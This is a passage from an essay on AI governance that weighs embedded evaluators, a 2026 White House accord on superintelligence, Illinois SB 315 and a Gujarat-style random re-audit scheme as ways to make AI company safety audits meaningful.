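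In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. Evaluators who work inside a company could see records that outsiders lack, such as those showing what managers knew when they chose a launch date. They could also notice when staff aren't following a written policy, because they would be there between formal reviews.

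The federal regulator of national banks kept examiners inside Wells Fargo for years. In its own 2017 review, the regulator found that these examiners knew in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives. When they asked the head of the branch division about the number, she replied that the bank encouraged employees to complain, and they did not press further. Evaluators embedded in a company may likewise come to adopt its managers' view of the company. Even if they stay independent, they will not reduce the pressure to launch unless they can delay a release or publish their objections.

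On September 29, 2026, six technology executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
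- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

The accord is not legally enforceable. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). With these dates, it is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but much harder to tell whether the auditor changes anything.

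Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the signatories have no common testing method or government-appointed auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the greatest risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but the Gujarat experiment supports her. Gujarat's ordinary audits had rules on qualifications, rotation and punishment that the accord lacks, and many of the reports were still false.

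The accord therefore does not change the auditor's incentives. It also does little about means–ends decoupling, since the auditor only has to assess whether the controls operate as intended. The board committee could counter launch pressure, but only if directors are willing to use it for that purpose.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a voluntary promise, and an outside audit should make it riskier for a company to ignore its own safety policy. But an annual audit comes at a predictable time and can miss decisions made between audits. At the pace of OpenAI's major launches during Robinson's time there, a company would have three or four major launches in that gap. A company could also loosen its policy before the audit and pass by complying with the weaker version.

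Kroll and colleagues warn that audits and documentation can become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals". Appointing an official critic can fail the same way. In experiments on group decisions, people assigned to play devil's advocate have had limited effects, because the others know the dissent is part of the procedure. Kroll and colleagues think a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions. Evaluators embedded in companies would have access to information, but companies have reasons not to give them influence over decisions.

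The six signatories could adopt most of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign a qualified auditor to each company. A second team could then repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. Finding independent teams would be difficult because few organizations have the skills to test the most advanced models, and many of those already work with the companies. Gujarat's engineers could show that a first measurement was wrong by measuring again, because a sample of wastewater contains a definite amount of pollution. Repeating a safety test can show whether the first auditor reported the result honestly, but not whether a model that passes is safe.
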